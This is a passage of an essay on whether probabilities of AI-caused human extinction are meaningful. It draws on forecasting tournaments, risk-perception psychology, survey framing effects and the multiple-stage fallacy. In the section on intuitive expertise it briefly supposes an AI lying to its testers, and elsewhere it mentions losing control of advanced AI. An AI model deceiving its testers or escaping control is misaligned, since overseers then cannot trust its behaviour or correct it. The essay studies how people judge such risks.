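In his defence of probabilities in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that someone who knew nothing at all about whether AI could destroy the world should give it 50%. Most people find that absurd, and he takes their reaction to show that they do know something, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world and that AI seems more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. Once they have weighed what they know, they have some view of how likely the catastrophe is, and they can use a percentage to share it. If he is right, an official who refuses to give a number and does nothing has still made a judgement, but one that nobody else can examine.

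In an unpublished study that Beard and colleagues describe, David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they disputed that this could ever happen. He then challenged them to give a fundamental reason why not, and had them imagine what such a disease would be like. Only one still called it impossible, now explaining that public health measures would always be enough to stop it. The initial denial had rested on this belief, which other people could now question.

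Alexander's 50% is less convincing. A person who knew nothing could also divide the future into three equally likely outcomes, in which AI kills everyone, some people or nobody, and would then give extinction a 33% chance. His argument also shows only that people have a judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor never denied. They largely agree with him in principle and dispute only whether such a judgement is reliable enough to justify a law.

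### What forecasters lose by rounding

Leaving a judgement vague can do harm too. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) before testing whether numbers contain information that vaguer language would lose.

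The researchers used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. The forecasts answered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few equal categories and moved each forecast to the middle of its category, as if the person had used only a few words. With three categories, which might stand for low, medium and high, 95% becomes 83%. They then compared the Brier scores before and after this change.

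| Categories | All forecasters, mean increase in error | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 22% | 562% | 142% |
| 3 | 12% | 7% | 236% | 55% |
| 7 | 2% | 1% | 40% | 10% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. The accuracy they lost through rounding looks enormous partly because their errors were so small. If a forecaster says 95% and the event happens, rounding her forecast to 83% makes her squared error eleven times as large, although both forecasts were good.

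The study is strong evidence that numbers are meaningful for one-off political events, but much weaker evidence that they are meaningful for extinction. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data cannot show whether the findings hold for forecasts several years ahead. Beard and colleagues report that superforecasters' success fell considerably on questions more than a year away. Rounding a forecast also loses information only if the forecast contained some, and nobody can check whether extinction forecasts do.

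Most of the probabilities people give for extinction would fall in the lowest of the seven categories, from 0% to 14%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme estimates made the Brier score 3.4% worse on average but slightly better on the median question. Rounding improved both the average and the median under the logarithmic rule. Superforecasters lost accuracy when the researchers rounded their extreme estimates, but a listener may learn almost nothing from whether an ordinary person says 2% or 10%.

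### Stating a range

*Imprecise probability* represents a belief as a range, so someone who can't honestly choose between 2% and 10% doesn't have to use words instead of numbers. For example, a forecaster who puts the chance of a war at between 1% and 10% would pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $100 if war breaks out, and would sell one for $10 or more. At prices in between, she may decline to do either.

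Beard and colleagues describe a related method, in which a person says only how strongly each piece of evidence supports each outcome. In their illustration, evidence of how well humans adapt gives a 30% probability that humanity survives the next 1,000 years and a 10% probability that it doesn't. The other 60% is assigned to neither outcome, so the chance of survival could be anything from 30% to 90%. A formula then combines the ranges from different pieces of evidence.

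A range of probabilities can settle some decisions but not others. Suppose the researcher replaces her 10% with a range from 0.1% to 10%. She should support a precaution that is worth taking at any risk above 0.01%, and oppose one that is worth taking only above 20%. The range doesn't settle whether to support a precaution that is worth taking only above 1%, so she needs a further rule, such as acting on the upper end when a mistake would be permanent.

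Ranges can also make people pass up a guaranteed gain. The forecaster who gave a range for the probability of war may decline to buy a ticket for $4, and a minute later decline to sell one for $5. If she had accepted both offers, she would have made a dollar whether or not war broke out. She can avoid this by considering the offers together, but people often don't know what the next offer will be.

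The ends of a range can be as hard to justify as a single number, since a researcher may have no better reason for 0.1% than for 0.01%. Alexander thinks that asking for probabilities about probabilities is obscure, and that people can give a single number and treat it as tentative. A researcher who wants one number for calculating expected deaths should use the average of the possibilities, not the middle one. If she finds 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally credible, the average is 3.7%. This average is high because the 10% possibility would mean the most expected deaths, so it isn't necessarily an exaggeration of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor complain about. They say that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards the high end of their range.

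### Expert judgement in 2026

Researchers who model AI risk still depend heavily on opinion. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The paper mainly covers the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with some ways of losing control of AI, so its conclusions apply only indirectly to extinction.

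Jackson and colleagues regard expert judgement as usable but expensive and prone to bias. It usually needs a structured process and an experienced facilitator, and experts struggle to give informed answers without earlier data. Modellers often turn to experts because tests of AI systems don't measure what a risk model needs. A test may show that a system can write malicious code, for example, but not how often criminals would succeed with it. Jackson and colleagues warn that relying too much on experts only moves the uncertainty into the experts' opinions.

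The estimates could come from three sources. Specialists in a field such as cybersecurity give the most valid answers, but few of them also know enough about AI. General forecasters with good records might partly replace them, though nobody knows whether their skill extends to such technical questions. Language models simulating experts are cheap, and in some recent work their estimates closely matched people's. But these estimates reflect the models' training data, and using them means relying on AI to judge the danger from AI. Policymakers may also be less willing to trust them.

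A more detailed model doesn't solve the problem. Some participants thought that extra detail could give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Since nobody can test the models against actual catastrophes, Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as altering a doubtful figure to see how much the result changes.

They also suggest building several models on different assumptions, because agreement about which measures work best may matter more than an accurate estimate of the total risk. Suppose one model puts a risk at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. In both, one measure would halve the risk and an equally expensive one would cut it by a tenth. A government can choose the better measure without knowing which model is right. It still has to decide whether that measure is worth the money, and the two models' estimates of its benefit differ by a factor of 100.

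## Can a gut feeling be right about something that has never happened?

A government that cannot tell whether a risk is 0.1% or 10% might hope to rely on the intuition of people who know AI well. Yudkowsky, Carlsmith, and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about how far to trust that intuition. Psychologists have spent half a century studying what makes dangers seem likely or alarming, and their experiments give separate reasons for distrusting a researcher's calm and for distrusting fear.

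### Misjudged causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to compare 41 causes of death. They were shown 106 pairs and said which cause in each pair killed more Americans, and by how much. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose strokes. Most students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many.

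In another experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly deaths from each cause. The researchers told about half of them that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, to give them a sense of scale. This group overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
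| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues also thought people overestimated how common dramatic deaths were. They attributed this to *availability*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 184 issues of the local newspaper, murder victims appeared 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide was more common. The newspaper reported no deaths from diabetes.

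This became a standard textbook example of how the media distort people's sense of risk, but part of it has not replicated. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the original data along with two later studies, of 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. The media over-reported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the Americans of the 1970s overestimated them. The combined evidence that drama had no effect on people's estimates was five to seven times stronger than the evidence that it had one. People's estimates followed the deaths they knew of among friends, relatives and acquaintances much more closely than they followed media coverage.

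Pachur compared only the order in which people ranked the causes, so his result is compatible with the tendency to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. News coverage could also still make people more afraid, because he studied estimates of frequency, not fear.

If Pachur is right, films about killer robots may have less effect on how likely human extinction seems than people who dismiss worries about AI often assume, because viewers can discount what they have seen on a screen. People are influenced more by what has happened to those they know. Human extinction has never happened, so nobody knows anyone who died that way. This makes extinction feel less likely, whether the true risk is negligible or enormous.

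Yudkowsky's review *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), written for a 2008 book, finds the same pattern in research on floods. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that could happen. Dams can lead people to take fewer precautions by stopping small floods, and a rare large flood then does so much damage that the yearly average goes up. Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. Someone who has seen only minor AI failures may likewise use them to judge how bad the worst could be.

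### Dread and unfamiliarity

Fear depends on more than how many people a hazard kills. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic describes a survey in which 40 members of the League of Women Voters and 15 risk experts ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. The League members ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused per year.

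Slovic found that two qualities explained much of the public's answers. Hazards that inspire *dread* seem uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many people at once. *Unknown* hazards are new, hard to observe and poorly understood. In 2016 Katherine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber repeated one of the original surveys with online participants and found much the same two qualities.

Extinction by AI has nearly all of these qualities, so dread and unfamiliarity should make the risk feel greater. The effect may be weaker for the researcher, because she uses language models every day and no longer finds them strange.

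It is also debatable whether dread is a mistake. The League members knew that nuclear power killed very few people in an average year, but they expected it to kill a great many in a disastrous one. Someone who ranks hazards by deaths in an average year will miss such a danger until the disaster happens. The same is true of extinction, for which the yearly count is zero until it happens.

### Feelings that barely notice the odds

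George Loewenstein and colleagues argued in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that people's emotional reaction to a risk can conflict with their judgement of it, because the judgement takes account of the odds while the emotion depends more on how vivid and near the danger is.

In a study from the same year, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock.

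| Chance of the bad outcome | Typical price to avoid losing $20 | Typical price to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

People would pay less than 50% more to avoid a shock when the chance of it was 99 times higher. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov also found that people neglect the odds of outcomes other than money, but in 2010 they offered an explanation other than emotion. They argued that people can easily calculate 1% of $20 but not 1% of a shock. The finding is therefore better supported than the claim that emotion causes it.

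The flyer can imagine a crash in detail, so knowing the odds does little to calm him. The researcher has no clear picture of how AI would kill her. She might feel about as calm if the risk were 50% as if it were 1%, so she can't infer the probability from how calm she feels.

Feelings also respond weakly to the number of victims. In 1993 William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Economists have criticised the design of that survey, and other studies have found some response to scale. Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell, for example, asked different groups how much they would pay to reduce a risk from drinking water. When the number of deaths described was about 600 times higher, people would pay about four times as much.

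If feelings work this way, the death of eight billion people will not feel a thousand times worse than the death of eight million. This makes people less alarmed about extinction than its scale warrants, but it has no bearing on how likely extinction is. The researcher's 10% estimate could be exactly right even though she feels far too little alarm about extinction.

### Learning about a rare event by reading and by living

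The researcher got her 10% from reading arguments, but her sense of safety comes from years in which no catastrophe happened. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested whether people treat rare events differently when they learn about them from experience instead of from reading.

In one experiment, 100 students in Haifa chose between pairs of gambles from a set of six. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice for real money. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Only 36% of the students who had read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned by clicking. Over the six problems, the average difference between the groups was 36 percentage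 points. Students who read the odds chose as if rare events were more likely than they really were, while those who learned by clicking chose as if such events were less likely.

Many clickers had not seen the rare event. They typically clicked about 15 times, or around seven times per button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of disaster has a 48% chance of never seeing it.

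The effect has replicated, though it is smaller than the first study suggested. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was about 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on how they measured it. It was about 20 points when one option was safe, but much smaller when both were risky.

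Small samples were the main cause of the gap, but Wulff and colleagues found that some of it remained even when people's experience matched the true odds almost exactly. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar suggested in 2006 that small samples explained the whole gap, but *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) disputes this.

Hertwig and colleagues use vaccination to show how this could lead people to disagree outside the laboratory. Parents can read that a certain childhood vaccine causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. A doctor knows that figure too, but has probably never seen one of these seizures. Suppose she has vaccinated 500 children. If the figure is right, there is a 96% chance that she has seen no seizures. If the true risk were ten times as high, the chance would still be 70%. Her experience is evidence that the vaccine is safe, but probably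 weaker evidence than it feels to her.

The researcher's experience is even weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because no living person can have experienced the event, but it still lowers the risk she feels. Reading "10%" in repeated headlines may raise it, if people overreact to rare events they learn about from descriptions. Both effects may act on her at once, which could be why she can sincerely defend her number and still feel safe.

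### Stories with many parts

Even professional forecasters can commit the conjunction fallacy. In a study that Yudkowsky cites, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group how likely it was that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its scenario required both events.

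Details can also make people pay more for less coverage. Business students about to travel to Bangkok would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but $7.44 for insurance on the entire trip, which included that flight.

A vivid account of an AI inventing a virus and releasing it from a hidden laboratory may therefore make the risk feel higher than it should. But people also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If a disaster could happen in seven independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 52%. Yudkowsky points out that humanity could die out in many ways, including some that nobody has foreseen. Someone who rejects each story as far-fetched may underestimate their combined probability.

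Reassuring stories can mislead too. Suppose a company says its AI is safe because of five safeguards, all of which have to work. If each has an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all five work is only 59%, even though the list sounds thorough.

### Why a list of biases cannot settle it

The researcher could try to correct her feeling for these effects, but nobody knows how large they are for AI. Suppose her gut feeling is 10%. She thinks her lack of experience and of vivid images has lowered the odds she feels, and that dread and detailed stories have raised them, each by a factor of between 2 and 20. Without those influences, her feeling could be anywhere from about 1% to 53%. These factors are invented, but she can't get better ones from the experiments.

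In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer, so they could show that people were wrong. Lichtenstein and colleagues had death statistics, and Hertwig and colleagues had set the odds themselves. Nobody knows the right answer for extinction. A critic who traces someone's fear to films, or someone's calm to a lack of experience, has explained how the feeling might have arisen, but the feeling could still be about right.

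Knowing about a bias may not help much either. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned 30 people about the effects of publicity and vivid memories, and asked them not to let these influence their answers. Their answers were no better than those of people who had not been warned. In a second attempt, the researchers asked people to improve earlier mistaken answers. When people were given a full explanation of what had probably caused the mistakes, 54% of the new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52% without the explanation.

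Yudkowsky describes a similar failure with *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an event was predictable once it has happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% said precautions were unnecessary. Of those also told that the flood had happened, 57% said the city had been negligent. A third group was told about the flood and asked to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% still said the city had been negligent. If past disasters look predictable, people may expect to see the next one coming, which is another reason they might be too calm about AI.

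### When intuition becomes a skill

Some gut feelings are very accurate, and the psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman agreed about when they are. Klein has spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition works, while Kahneman spent much of his showing how often intuition fails. They expected to disagree when they began working together, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they report that they agreed about most of the issues that matter.

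Klein had studied fire crew commanders, who rarely compared options. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, thought of one plan and imagined carrying it out. If they saw a problem, they changed the plan or considered another. Their sense that a building was about to collapse came from more than ten years of real fires and training.

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He and Klein conclude that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

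They give two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must contain reliable clues to what will happen next, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. The outcome need not be certain. A good poker player still loses many hands, but the cards follow stable odds and she soon learns who won. They think medicine and firefighting offer fairly reliable clues, while long-term political forecasts and predictions of individual share prices offer almost none. The second condition partly depends on the first. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

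Judgements about AI extinction fail both tests. Someone may feel that an AI lying to its testers is a step towards catastrophe, or a routine fault that engineers will fix. Nobody has seen which of many civilisations survived building such systems, so nobody knows how well this kind of lying predicts the outcome. Feedback is also missing, as it is for any forecast of extinction.

This counts against fear and calm equally. A pessimist who has thought about AI for twenty years and an optimist who has built AI systems for as long have both practiced without feedback. Either could still be right, but only because of good arguments or good luck, and other people can learn very little from how strongly either one feels.

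### The parts of the question that do get feedback

Specialists can develop skill at some of the smaller judgements that go into an estimate.

| Judgement | When the person learns the answer |
|---|---|
| Whether a safeguard will survive an attack by testers | Often within hours or days |
| Whether the next model will pass a particular test | Usually within months |
| Whether people could control a system far more capable than themselves | Not until someone builds one |
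| Whether AI will cause human extinction | Never, if it does |

A researcher who writes down what she expects of each new model, and later checks whether she was right, may develop a good feel for how fast AI is improving. If she says progress seems to be speeding up, others have some reason to listen even if she can't fully explain why. Someone who never records her guesses may learn much less, because in hindsight she will believe she saw each advance coming.

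Even a skilled specialist gives different answers to the same question on different days. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians use personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a simple formula to imitate each clinician's judgements. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because the formulas applied the same standards every time.

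The parts with feedback also have limited influence on the final estimate. Suppose the researcher's 10% comes from an 80% chance that someone builds advanced AI and a 12.5% chance of doom if they do. If her feel for progress leads her to raise the 80% to 95%, her estimate rises only to about 12%. But changing the 12.5% to 1% would lower her estimate to 0.8%, and changing it to 50% would raise it to 40%. She can't learn which of these figures to use from test scores, however much experience she has with them. That experience may even make her too confident about the chance of doom, because judging it may feel to her like judging progress.

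### An objection that nobody can put into words

The researcher may still be calm because she has noticed a flaw in the argument for doom that she can't yet describe. People sometimes know things they can't explain. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew, but researchers asked them about particular babies and gradually identified the signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

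Sick babies show real signs, and a blood test soon shows whether a nurse was right. The researcher has neither advantage. But she is objecting to an argument, and if she has spent years finding mistakes in proofs or computer programs, her sense that a step is wrong could be very useful when the step is of a familiar kind. It is less useful when she is judging how a machine far more capable than people would behave. A few of the signs the nurses used mean the opposite in adults, and clues learned from today's AI could mislead her in the same way about a much more advanced system.

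She can investigate her objection much as the researchers investigated the nurses' hunches, by asking what sets it off. Suppose the argument is that AI will become far more capable than people and pursue goals nobody intended, and that people will be unable to stop it. She can imagine the same steps leading to a milder ending, such as a company losing control of its accounts for a month. If the argument now seems fine, she was probably objecting to how strange or terrible the conclusion was. If it still seems wrong, she can go through the steps one at a time until the feeling returns, then look for examples in which that step failed.

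If she still can't name a flaw, the objection may deserve some weight, and how much depends on how often she objects to sound arguments. In the earlier example, the argument had an even chance of being sound, and the risk was 10% if it was sound and 1% if it wasn't, or 5.5% overall. Suppose she would feel this kind of objection to 80% of flawed arguments, but also to 40% of sound arguments with strange conclusions. The chance that the argument is sound then falls from 50% to 33%, and her estimate of the risk falls to 4%. If she would instead object to 75% of those sound arguments, her estimate falls only to about 5.4%.

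Someone who finds an argument absurd could check how often that feeling has been right before, using arguments that once seemed absurd to her and have since proved right or wrong. She would have to include the ones she dismissed and never thought about again, which are the hardest to remember. An engineer who feels uneasy about a new AI system but can't say why could check her record of false alarms in the same way.

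## How far stated probabilities depend on how the question is asked

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to die out by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In a follow-up survey, the institute reworded the questions for people from the same sample. It showed them ten events with known chances and asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of human extinction by 2100. The probabilities they gave in this format were far lower.

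| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a world of eight billion people, a 5% risk means 400 million expected deaths and a risk of 1 in 15 million means about 530. Many of these graduates seem to have had no belief precise enough to decide between 5% and 1 in 15 million, although people who defend stated probabilities usually assume that a stated number reflects a belief the person holds.

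This was not visible in the percentages. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median answer was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among subject experts, so an answer of 5% looks sensible by comparison.

### Odds, examples or both

The follow-up survey changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which change lowered the answers. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People's answers tend to move toward numbers they have just seen, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Someone who has just read about lightning deaths and newborns becoming president may also group extinction with these very unlikely events.

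Asking for a percentage also anchors people's answers. Someone who thinks in whole numbers can't choose anything between "impossible" and 1 in 100. One reader of the announcement pointed out that people usually see percentages used for moderate chances, as in elections, and odds used for tiny ones, as in lotteries. Someone who only wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" might therefore answer 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds.

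Another reader expected the examples to matter more than the answer format and suggested testing the two separately. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as death by lightning at 0.0003%. Another would answer in odds after seeing only common ones, such as a die landing on five. If the first group still said about 5%, the examples could not be the main cause.

The format can also change how large a chance feels. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) summarises research in which people generally found "1 in 20" more threatening than "5%", and "5 in 100" more threatening than "1 in 20". If every chance feels bigger when written as odds, a person mapping backward from a mild worry will choose a smaller chance in that format. This would lower the answers, as happened in the survey, but it could hardly explain a fall by a factor of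 750,000.

The lower answers might still be more considered, because a graduate who said 5% may not have noticed that this made extinction thousands of times more likely than death by lightning. But the lightning figure comes from counting deaths and has no bearing on what AI will do, so seeing it may only have made any serious estimate look absurd.

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said that the staff were surprised by the size of the effect and expected a smaller one among the tournament's participants. The employee reasoned that most of the experts already had views on these risks, so the way the question was asked would affect their answers less, and that superforecasters are more used to converting between odds and percentages. Both reasons are plausible, but a reader replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If the superforecasters'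 answers fell only a thousandfold, their 1% would become 1 in 100,000.

The researcher's 10% probably depends less on how the question is asked than the graduates' 5% does, because 1 in 10 is a familiar chance in either format. She can check by saying aloud that extinction is more than three times as likely as rolling two sixes. If she then wants to withdraw her estimate, she may have chosen 10% mainly because it sounds modest on a scale that goes up to 100.

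### Why skilled forecasters may not help much

Superforecasters earned their reputation in a tournament whose organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, as AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains. Someone can have an excellent record on such questions without having shown that they can tell a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million.

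Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, described how the institute hoped to test that ability after its own tournament, the XPT. It planned to check whether top forecasters contradicted themselves about very rare events, and to have them judge events in simulated worlds where the researchers could work out the true chances. It was also testing comparisons with known risks, such as being struck by lightning, but these could anchor answers in the same way as the list in the graduates' survey.

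In a later interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director still said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." He thought the tournament's figures might be too high or too low, but that they were worth recording so people could see where they disagreed.

Readers of the 2023 plan suggested that a forecaster first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. They also suggested that an interviewer read her answers back to her. If she gives 1% to extinction from any biological cause and 0.8% to extinction from a natural pandemic, she has implied, perhaps without meaning to, that natural pandemics make up 80% of the biological risk.

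Another reader suspected that many forecasters were picturing a loss of 99% or 99.99% of humanity rather than extinction. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived, which from eight billion is a loss of 99.99994%. A loss of 99% would leave 80 million people alive, so even a careful forecaster who pictured it would be estimating the probability of a different outcome.

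Morris mentions that some defenders of the precautionary principle also see this uncertainty as a reason for caution. They argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. A reader objected that people rarely think about chances as small as 0.000001%, so they probably say 0.001% when they mean something smaller more often than they make the opposite mistake. If he is right, the larger figure already contains a margin of safety. But he is guessing about ordinary habits, and the graduates' median of 1 in 15 million shows that people will give tiny figures when the question prompts them to.

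### How wording changed the answers of AI researchers

AI researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked them for forecasts in two ways. Some questions asked for the year by which an event would be 10%, 50% or 90% likely. Others asked how likely the event was within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both forms ask about the same belief, so a researcher who says an event is 50% likely by 2060 should also answer 50% when asked how likely it is by that year.

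The form of the question affected respondents' answers to every prediction question in the survey, as it had in pilot studies. The organisers averaged the results of the two forms. This avoids choosing between them, but if only one form misleads people, the average is still partly wrong. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences of its own, likewise gave each respondent one form or the other.

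Small changes in wording also affected estimates of catastrophe. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and put three versions of the question to different groups.

| What the researchers judged | Median |
|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% |
| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |

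A catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of AI catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than AI catastrophe in general. Yet the median probability given for it was twice as high. Separate groups answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted herself, but the pattern matches the conjunction fallacy. Mentioning a loss of control may have made people think of a way for disaster to happen that the general wording left out.

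The same survey found a much larger effect on dates. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. The forecasts are now three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since, but the gap is a problem whichever date is right.

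These effects are tiny compared with the graduates' factor of 750,000. A doubling from 5% to 10% would not change what most governments ought to do, but it means that surveys with medians of 5% and 10% may have polled people with the same opinions.

### When 50% means "I don't know"

Surveys that ask for a probability often get suspiciously many answers of exactly 50%. In a 1999 paper, Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin concluded that some people were using 50% to mean "fifty-fifty", a phrase that can express having no idea rather than a probability. Fewer respondents chose 50% when they had a scale with numbers marked on it.

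Answers of "fifty-fifty" that mean "I have no idea" distort averages. Suppose 80 of the 100 people in a survey think the risk of extinction is 1%, and the other 20 have no idea and say 50%. The mean is 10.8%, although nobody in the survey believes anything close to that. The median is still 1%, but if more than half said "fifty-fifty", it would be 50%.

Researchers can explain the probability scale in advance. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* told respondents that 50% means an event is "equally likely as unlikely". This helps people who misunderstood the scale, but not people who have no view, who need a "don't know" option.

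An interviewer can test whether someone means 50% as a probability by asking her separately how likely AI, nuclear war and a pandemic are to be the cause of human extinction this century. If she says 50% each time, her answers add up to 150%. At most one of the three can be the cause, so she can't mean all of these figures as probabilities.

### Splitting a disaster into steps

When someone estimates a risk by breaking it into steps and multiplying their probabilities, the result depends heavily on which steps they list. If ten things must all happen before AI causes a catastrophe, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the estimated chance of catastrophe is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Someone else could list ten things that must all go right for humanity to survive and give each of those 80%, which would put the chance of catastrophe at about 89%.

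| Required steps, each 80% likely | Chance of doom if doom requires them all | Chance of doom if survival requires them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 89% |

The arithmetic in both lists is correct. But 80% feels like a cautious figure for almost any step, so whoever chooses the steps can decide the answer without noticing.

Yudkowsky calls one version of this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. A person lists many stages that an event must pass through, gives each a moderate probability and concludes that the event is very unlikely. A well-known example is a 2015 article in which Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican nominee for president. A 50% chance at each stage gives 1.6% overall, and Silver put Trump's chances at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. The method has a flaw that would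 have produced a low number in any case, although Trump's win alone can't show that 2% was wrong.

The flaw is that each probability should assume that the earlier stages have already happened. Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of being strong, in which case he survives each of six stages with a probability of 90%. Otherwise he is weak, and survives each with a probability of 40%. Judged separately, every stage has a 50% chance, because 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% is 50%. The chance that he survives all six is

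0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 11%,

which is about seven times the 1.6% that comes from multiplying 50% by itself. By the sixth stage he has survived five, so he is almost certainly strong, and his chance of surviving the last one is about 87%. People find it hard to imagine in advance how much their view would change after five surprises. They may also avoid figures such as 98% because these seem overconfident, and they may leave out other routes to the same result.

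Defenders of the method reply that these mistakes come from how it is used, and that a careful person can avoid them. Some events require many things to happen, and multiplying the probabilities of those steps then rightly gives a low estimate. If having several stages were enough reason to dismiss a low estimate, nobody could argue that a complicated event was unlikely. People also make the opposite mistake of finding detailed stories too believable, as the conjunction fallacy shows.

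A person who estimates a catastrophe's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it can check the result by also estimating the whole outcome directly. If the steps multiply to 1% but her direct estimate is 10%, she has to find out which is wrong. She can also merge two steps and see whether her total changes. If it does, at least one of her figures depended on how she divided the problem.

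### Why listing more causes raises the total

Estimates fall when a question splits an event into steps that must all happen, but rise when it lists separate causes. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students about the causes of death in the United States. On average, the students put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58%. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three averages added up to 73%, although both descriptions cover the same deaths.

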